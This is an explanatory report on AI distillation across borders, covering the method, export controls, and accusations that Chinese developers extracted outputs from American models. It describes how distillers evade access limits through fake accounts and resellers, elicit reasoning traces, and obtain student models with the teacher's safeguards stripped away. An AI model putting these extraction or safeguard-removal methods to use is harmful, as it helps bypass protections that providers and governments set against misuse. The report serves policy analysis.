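# Cross-border distillation: whether AI capabilities restricted in one country escape through generated text

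## What distillation is and how a chain crosses borders

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI developers routinely distil their own large models, which are expensive to run, into smaller ones that they can sell cheaply. Distillation becomes a political matter when the teacher and student belong to companies in different countries and one of those countries wants to keep the teacher's capabilities to itself.

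In one small documented case, described in a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a model made by the American company OpenAI. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the work and is based on Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents.

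Alibaba publishes Qwen2.5 models as open weights, so anyone may download, run and modify them, and American companies do. In the Microsoft Research paper *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models as students on text from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat.

Together, the two cases form a loop in which text from an American model trains a Chinese one, the weights go online, and an American firm builds on them. Nothing suggests that the weights Microsoft used, which were from smaller members of the Qwen2.5 family, carried anything from o1. But if the United States had restricted a capability that the original text carried, the restriction could fail both abroad, where the Chinese developer would have the capability, and at home, where anybody could download it. Whether it does depends on how much of the capability survives distillation,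 and that depends partly on which kind of distillation the student model's developers can carry out.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. Several of its examples were image classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label for an image. Ordinary training gives such a model only the right label. A trained teacher model also provides the small probabilities it assigns to the wrong labels. For a photograph of a BMW, it might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities reflect how the teacher generalises, and a student model can learn them.

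The trouble is that the numbers are very small. An image of a 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and differences of that size barely move the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened both models' probabilities with a temperature $T$. If $v_i$ is the teacher's raw score for label $i$ and $z_i$ the student's, then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

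At $T=1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ makes the small ones more visible. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\log q_c^{(1)}.$$

The left-hand term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The right-hand term is the usual reward for the correct label $c$, with the student at temperature 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. (Recent textbooks, among them *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), write the left-hand term as a Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The two versions differ by a quantity that the student cannot change, so they train it identically.)

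The factor $T^2$ stops the teacher's contribution from fading as the temperature rises. The gradient of the unscaled sum with respect to $z_i$ is $(q_i-p_i)/T$, and at high temperatures $q_i-p_i$ also shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. With $N$ labels and scores centred on zero, the gradient is then about $(z_i-v_i)/(NT^2)$, which means the student is copying the teacher's raw scores.

Distillation worked well when Hinton and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set once they had raised its built-in bias towards that label, though they chose the size of the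 correction on the test set itself, which inflates the figure somewhat. The small network had learnt about threes only from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

In a language model, the labels are tokens (words and pieces of words), and the student must match the teacher's probabilities at every position in a text. This requires the teacher's owner to share the full probability distribution for each next token, and both models to split text into tokens in the same way. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest teachers usually meet neither requirement. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), token probabilities were widely available in the early days of commercial interfaces, but many providers have since restricted them because outsiders could use them to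 extract information about the model.

### Training on text alone

Restricting the probabilities does not end distillation, because there is a version that needs only the teacher's writing. It goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who were trying to shrink translation systems. A developer collects prompts $x$, gets an answer $y$ from the teacher to each, and trains the student to make those answers more probable:

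$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher, $p_\theta$ the student, and $y_{<i}$ the part of the answer that comes before token $i$.

The only thing in this formula that comes from the teacher is $y$. A customer who pays for a request to a commercial model gets back exactly that, one answer drawn from $p_T(\cdot\mid x)$, so an ordinary account supplies everything the method requires. Nor does the student aim at a poorer target than before. For any given prompt,

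$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $H(p_T)$, the teacher's entropy, does not depend on the student. The only way to lower the average loss is to bring the student's distribution closer to the teacher's.

Learning from text alone is less efficient than learning from the teacher's probabilities. If a teacher would continue a sentence one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, a developer who can read the probabilities learns the split from a single request. A developer who sees only text has to ask many times to estimate it. In practice few people do this, and the results can still be good. Kim and Rush used one translation per sentence, the highest-ranked in a search through the teacher's candidates. They estimated that such a translation held on average about 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English.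 Their best student nevertheless ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

This is now the standard approach when the teacher is a commercial model such as GPT-5 or Claude, according to *SODA* (2026). The training step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given example answers. The student is usually at least a base model, which has been pre-trained on large text collections but not yet trained further for tasks. Often, as in the Microsoft experiments, it is a finished chat model.

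Text also carries the teacher's style, which the developer may not want. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that a teacher's writing mixes its decisions with its phrasing and tone, and that a small student spends part of its training learning the phrasing. Chi and colleagues saw a sign of this too. Their student fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher than a student trained by another method, but it scored lower. Similarity in style is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned a skill from the teacher.

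The most valuable text is usually the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. Libon and colleagues call it an especially rich signal because the student model learns how to break a problem down as well as what the answer is. They cite the small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled from its own R1. American providers have responded by hiding the full traces. OpenAI returns only summaries of them for its o-series models, and Anthropic does the same for its Claude 4.

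### When the teacher marks the student's work

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher's answers learns only from situations the teacher encountered. Once the student makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that none of the examples covered, and its errors compound. So developers also have the student attempt tasks itself, and look for a way to score the attempts.

The teacher can score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training shifts it towards whatever scored well, so the developer needs a source of scores, called a reward model. A developer can send a strong commercial model the task, the student's attempt and a marking scheme, and get a grade back as text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for this, among other things. The post also describes prompts that have the teacher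 write the tasks, by the tens of thousands. A student trained this way may never see one of the teacher's answers. It still picks up the teacher's standard for good work, though a grade holds far less information than a page of reasoning.

On-policy distillation gives a much finer score, one for each token. The student writes a response, and the developer runs the teacher over it to see how probable the teacher would have found every token in its place. The score that *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses amounts to the logarithm of a ratio,

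$$A_t = \log \frac{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

with $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_\theta$ for the student, as before. Where the teacher rates the token as likelier than the student does, the score is positive and training makes the token more common. Averaged over the student's own writing, the sum of these scores is the negative of $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T)$, so raising it pulls the student towards the teacher. The direction of the divergence matters. The student pays for writing things that the teacher would not write, and pays nothing for leaving out some of what the teacher would. For a small model that cannot hold everything, this is often a good bargain.

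On-policy distillation normally requires more than text. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) trains the student on the teacher's log-probabilities at every position, using only the 16 tokens the student rates highest instead of the whole vocabulary. A text-only interface returns none of these log-probabilities.

Researchers have found partial substitutes. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes their common idea, which is to use the teacher's written answers to build feedback on the student's current attempts. Chi and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and used its output as the student's reward. The student and discriminator improved by training against each other. After training on 200,000 prompts, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 52.1 on a chat test graded by another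 OpenAI model, compared with 50.6 after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 51.7 for the teacher itself.

The student had already scored 50.0 before any distillation, 1.7 points from its teacher, so the fact that it apparently overtook the teacher cannot show much about how a large gap would close. The test also rewards pleasing chat answers, which require very different skills from difficult mathematics or days of programming. The experiment does show that a developer can do on-policy training with only the access a paying customer has.

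### The four links of a chain

A distillation chain is a series of two or more distillation or fine-tuning steps through which one model's outputs influence models whose makers never used it. Four things have to happen for a chain to leave a country and come back.

Distillation requires access to the teacher model, which most customers get by opening an account and accepting the provider's terms. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it says Chinese developers have gained access through resellers and false accounts. This report uses "unauthorised distillation" to mean training a model in breach of such terms or limits. The term does not mean the practice is illegal,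 since distillation as such breaks no law, as The Straits Times notes.

The distiller then collects the model's outputs. Libon and colleagues separate two budgets that people tend to merge: the number of requests a distiller can make and the number of good prompts it has. Prompts that draw out a valuable skill are costly to write. The distiller sorts and cleans the answers on its own machines, where the provider cannot interfere. Collections range from the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to three Chinese developers together. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. If the provider closes an account, it stops new answers, but the distiller keeps those it has already saved.

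Distillation requires chips and a student model that is already capable enough to benefit from the training. The Straits Times states that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The student's final scores reflect both its earlier training and the distillation, so outsiders find it hard to tell how much of its performance comes from another model's text.

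The last link in the chain is release and reuse. A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model, and others can distil from its outputs. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model or distil from it, and has no account that can be closed. They can also use the model's complete token probabilities and unabridged reasoning traces, kinds of output that the original teacher's interface withheld. A later step in a chain can therefore use a richer signal than the step that crossed the border, although it can pass on only what survived the crossing. Re-import occurs when people in the country where a restricted capability arose adopt a foreign model that is said to carry it. A firm that does this may never have agreed to the original teacher's terms, and may not know which model the teacher was.

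### What a state can restrict

Governments that want to restrict a capability can control chips, access to a running model, the export of weights, or AI self-improvement. Arguments about distillation often conflate these controls, which differ considerably in their legal standing in the United States.

Chips are the most heavily controlled. The United States requires a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, which ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes as a ban. Until recently, the controls did not cover renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule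 as a significant exception to that advice. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", export law's measure of computing capacity. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for some US-owned customers. These requirements affect the training link by making a student model more expensive to produce, but they do not restrict the teacher's text.

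Distillation starts with access to a running model, and companies impose most of the restrictions on that access through their terms and the regions they serve. The US government has also restricted access directly. An export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the directive before the end of the month. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major US use of export-control law against AI models themselves. The directive shows that the US government can enforce a restriction on access.

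Export controls on model weights have mostly gone unenforced. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control category for the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS then told its officials not to enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Enforcement would have made little difference to distillation anyway, because a student's makers don't need the teacher's weights, and the category excluded models whose weights were already public.

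Self-improvement means AI systems doing the research and training that produce their successors, with little or no human work. It can happen inside one company's data centre without anything crossing a border. The export rules cover goods, files and the people who receive them, and they do not stop a company with lawfully acquired chips from using its models to build the next ones. A limit on self-improvement itself is so far only a proposal. If one country adopted such a limit, it would bind the laboratories there, but the models they had already built could still answer customers abroad.

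## The view that distillation leaks restricted capabilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and several parts of the US government say that Chinese developers already distil American models on a significant scale. They claim that these developers have collected huge numbers of answers from American models in breach of the owners' terms, and that those answers account for much of what Chinese models can now do. If both claims are true, a restriction on chips or access protects a capability only until somebody abroad has collected enough of the model's answers. The accusers have published far more evidence that the answers were collected than that they account for the Chinese models' capabilities.

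### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The dispute began with R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 works through problems step by step and is an enhanced version of V3, the general-purpose language model DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported low training costs and modest hardware, which suggested that a Chinese company could approach the best American models despite export controls. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. When Fortune (2025) asked about the evidence, OpenAI declined to provide details.

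In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes that finding and adds that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This behavior is weak evidence of distillation, because by 2024 the public web was full of ChatGPT transcripts and a model could pick up the name from ordinary pre-training. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, thinks this first effort was small, probably a few accounts and a few thousand examples.

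OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access limits, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It also said it had seen similar behaviour from several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and occasionally from Russia. Mahmood reports that, according to the memo, distillers had also begun using OpenAI's models to filter training data and to stand in for human graders. OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI based these claims on an internal review and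 activity on its own platform, and the reports of the memo mention no count of requests.

Google published a report on the same day about attempts to copy its Gemini models. One campaign to extract reasoning traces used more than 100,000 prompts. Google named no group and wrote of companies and researchers "all over the world", so its report is better evidence that such extraction is common than that it is mainly Chinese.

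OpenAI's memo also said that a copied model often loses the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in biology and chemistry easier. Of the memo's arguments, this one most directly concerns restricted capabilities. Anthropic makes the same argument and adds that the danger multiplies if the copy's weights go online. The loss of safeguards is plausible because they show up in text mainly as refusals, and a distiller who wants useful examples throws refusals away, so the student learns the skill without the restraint. But a refusal also contains nothing dangerous to copy. Unless the distiller tricks the teacher into answering, general skill in reasoning or programming crosses the border, and the student's users can then apply it to things the teacher would have declined to do.

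### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic was the first accuser to give figures for named companies. In February 2026 it said three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
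|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the coordination of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

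Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the February attributions. It compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

It is harder to judge whether a given exchange was distillation or ordinary use. Anthropic looked for variations of one prompt sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. This test is sensible, and some of what Anthropic describes is hard to explain any other way. For example, DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which has little use except for making training data.

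It is unclear how much of MiniMax's use of Claude was distillation. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running, and when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller would do that, but so would any company that wanted the best version of Claude for writing software. US agencies have since said that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for both internal development and distillation. Anthropic published one approximate sample prompt with its February figures and no logs, so outsiders can assess its criterion but cannot check how accurately it sorted the 16 million exchanges.

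Anthropic also cannot see what happened to the answers after they left its servers. It claims that recent Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it cannot prove this from its counts.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, converts the 16 million exchanges into tokens to compare them with the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. It uses an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts R1's entire fine-tuning dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the tokens from the exchanges would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

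The arithmetic doesn't quite support that. A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, which is roughly one order of magnitude. The developers also did not take equal shares. Lambert's estimate implies about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset that CNAS uses for comparison. At the same rate, Moonshot's exchanges would come to about 32 to 85 billion tokens and MiniMax's to about 120 to 325 billion. These figures are crude, since exchanges vary in length and Anthropic counted only what it detected on its own service. Still, the case based on them is much stronger against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, the company most people associate with the accusation.

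Anthropic's June figures describe an even larger campaign. Lawfare reports that the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. In its letter, Anthropic warned that the campaign would help Chinese companies match the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview sooner. This is the most concrete form of the leak argument because it concerns a specific capability that a government would have good reason to restrict. However, the targets Anthropic listed were broader than hacking, so the warning rests on the assumption that a model that gets better at software engineering and long tasks also gets better at hacking.

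The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation that works on technological competition with China, collected these figures in October 2026. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives a headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but the four company figures on the same page add up to 45.35 million. The difference is probably due to rounding, since adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to Anthropic's "over 16 million" for the other three companies gives 44.8 million. SCSP describes the counts as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified, so its total is not independent evidence for Anthropic's figures.

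### The White House memo and the September advisory

The US government took up the accusation in a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

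Kratsios conceded, in a passage that Asia Times quotes, that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Later accusers tend to leave this out. He complained that such models let foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that distillers can strip out security measures in the process. If he is right, a restricted capability might leak in a weakened form, or only in the areas that benchmarks cover.

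The strongest official version of this view is a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 8 September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. It also says they reach the American models through intermediaries and shared accounts that hide who is asking.

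The word "core" goes well beyond anything that Kratsios, OpenAI or Anthropic had claimed. The agencies justify it by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that is weak evidence that the developers depend on distillation. A developer might go to great trouble for data that improves its model only modestly, particularly if the data is cheap. The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but they did publish lists of which American models each developer distilled and for what. In the entry for Moonshot, for example, they claim that the company trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

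These lists can be checked against release dates, and the one for DeepSeek does not fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The table gives the release months for most of the twelve.

| Teacher on the DeepSeek list | Released | Before the first R1 (January 2025)? | By mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
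| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |

OpenAI did not use the remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either way, at least eight of the twelve teachers did not exist when DeepSeek released R1, and three came out after the period when DeepSeek allegedly distilled them.

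Later versions of the student models explain part of this. DeepSeek released an updated R1 around the end of May 2025 (FDD dates it to June), and some developers said at the time that the update had learned from Gemini. DeepSeek also released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If "R1 and V3" means the whole line of models up to the end of 2025, every teacher on the list came out early enough to have contributed to at least one of them. The later versions don't explain the stated period, though, because DeepSeek could not have collected answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. The simplest explanation is that the end date is wrong and the collection continued into the autumn or later. That would be a careless error in a document of this kind, but it would not refute the accusation.

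The advisory is poor evidence that the first R1, the model that made distillation a political issue, got its reasoning from an American model, whatever it may show about DeepSeek's later work. The agencies say that DeepSeek wanted reasoning abilities, but of the teacher models they list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini were available in time, and OpenAI did not build any of these to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did build o1 to do this, but the agencies do not list it.

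Other entries are similarly imprecise. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after the first M2. Later M2 versions could again explain this. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes as open weights under a permissive licence, so a developer can train on its output without using a false account or breaching access limits. The agencies seem to have listed every American model they believe a company learned from, which is a broader category than unauthorised distillation.

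### What Chinese documents record

All the evidence discussed so far comes from the teachers' side, from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome and agencies that cannot show their sources. The November 2026 Reuters review that described the Shanghai project with o1 looked at the students' side. Readers can look up many of the papers it covers.

According to The Straits Times, Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training examples in foreign languages, improved and graded the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. Alibaba, which Anthropic and the agencies both accuse, had therefore openly described training its models on American output a year before the campaign that Anthropic reported. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described having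 GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found Chinese companies building software to automate the process. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents reported that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had also used the outputs of American models.

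Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation in general terms. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. The government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. This falls short of the state-backed campaign Mahmood describes, but is consistent with the agencies' milder phrase about government awareness.

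The review is good evidence that distillation from American models is widespread in China and that people there regard it as normal enough to publish. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because the teachers in these examples are OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 and many of the students are small. Researchers who publish their methods are also unlikely to be the ones running thousands of false accounts.

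### Whether distillation closed the gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this. Public arguments for the official's view are mostly indirect.

The best Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind the best American ones. Mahmood sees this as evidence of distillation, because he thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag, while distillers would naturally trail the models they copy. But developers who read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and buy more chips each year could also follow at a steady distance. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation accelerates Chinese AI.

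SCSP's figures weaken the timing argument. SCSP estimated the American lead by eye from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It put the lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the known campaigns cover only the last few of the sixteen months in which the lead shrank. The lead then widened during 2025, when several of the campaigns were under way. However, undetected distillation may have started earlier, and the lead might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not establish causation.

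CNAS offers a better argument, based on the companies' behaviour. The accused companies are technically capable and face intense competition, so their spending on distillation "would be a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. CNAS also observes that China has few firms selling expert-written training data of the kind American laboratories buy, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data from somewhere else. These points make it likely that distillation helps, but they give little idea of how much. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gets the balance about right in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026),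 where she finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but says that the public record leaves the size of the effect unclear.

### Distillation and chip controls

The accusers care about the size of the effect partly because export controls on chips are meant to keep China behind by limiting its computing power, and distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from computing done by others. When Claude works through a difficult programming task for a distiller, it runs on chips in a data centre that serves Anthropic, and the distiller receives the finished text. CNAS points out that this frees the developer's own scarce chips for other uses.

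Distillation probably saves the most computing in reinforcement learning, where a model improves only when some of its attempts succeed. If a problem is far too hard, the model can make thousands of attempts and learn almost nothing. Fine-tuning first on a stronger model's solutions lets the student solve more of the problems, which gives it successes to learn from. CNAS describes this as a cycle in which each gain makes the next round of training more productive. A developer with few chips can therefore skip the stage of training that would waste most of its computing.

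Anthropic argues that chip controls work despite distillation. It says that people who saw rapid Chinese progress as proof that innovation could get round the controls were misreading it, because part of that progress came from American models. It adds that "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips", so the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes a similar position and presents action against distillation as a way to get the most out of export controls.

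Anthropic gives no figures for its claim about chips, which looks overstated for simple fine-tuning. DeepSeek reported pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Lambert's highest estimate for all three developers together is 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of that, and training takes roughly the same compute per token in either phase. A company with enough chips to pre-train a large model therefore has enough to fine-tune it on everything Anthropic says the three took from Claude. The claim is more convincing for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to generate many attempts on its developer's chips, even if Claude writes the tasks and grades the results.

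So each argument holds for a different part of the process. Text from a strong teacher can replace much of the computing that goes into finding good solutions, but a developer still needs chips to build the base model and to run long reinforcement learning. Tighter chip controls would therefore make Chinese developers keener to distil but also limit what they could do with the text. Which effect is larger depends on what the developer already has. A developer with a strong base model, or access to someone else's open weights, is already past the stage at which chip controls would hurt it most.

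## The view that distillation is ordinary practice and a minor cause

Chinese officials, researchers who train models, and DeepSeek dispute different parts of the accusers' account. The officials argue that distillation is a normal and lawful technique. Nathan Lambert and other researchers argue that it explains little of what Chinese models can do. DeepSeek denies that it deliberately trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. These arguments often appear together, but none depends on the others. For example, distillation could be lawful and still account for most of China's progress.

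### Common practice and the law

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory a day after the US agencies published it. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the full statement. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a "neutral technical method" that model companies use worldwide. It objected that Washington was using security agencies to protect individual companies, and that those companies' user agreements contained unfair terms such as broad geographical restrictions. It offered talks, but promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The title of Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) indicates that the foreign ministry was blunter. Dropping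 the geographical restrictions would not settle the dispute, because Anthropic prohibits customers everywhere from training competing models without permission.

The commerce ministry also alleged a double standard. Its spokesperson said that American companies' own reports show they have "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to the English text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The statement names no company or report, but the charge has some basis. Lambert writes in *The distillation panic*, a May 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. The training method is comparable, but the access differs, because Chinese developers had published those weights for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of using false accounts.

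Chinese officials seem to have taken a softer line in private. In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official quoted by The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against such theft, but made no concrete commitments. If this account, which comes only from the US side, is accurate, both governments distinguish legitimate distillation from theft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions that month only for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft". Chinese developers are apparently unsure how to make this distinction. One person told Reuters that they had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised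 collection for training.

The American agencies themselves call distillation a "legitimate and useful technique", in a passage that ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes from the advisory. Plenty of people in the American industry go further and say that companies routinely learn from competitors' models:

- Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks called it "par for the course" in January 2025 and compared it to carmakers examining one another's engines. Asia Financial, which carried the Reuters report, notes that Databricks does not do this where terms of service forbid it.
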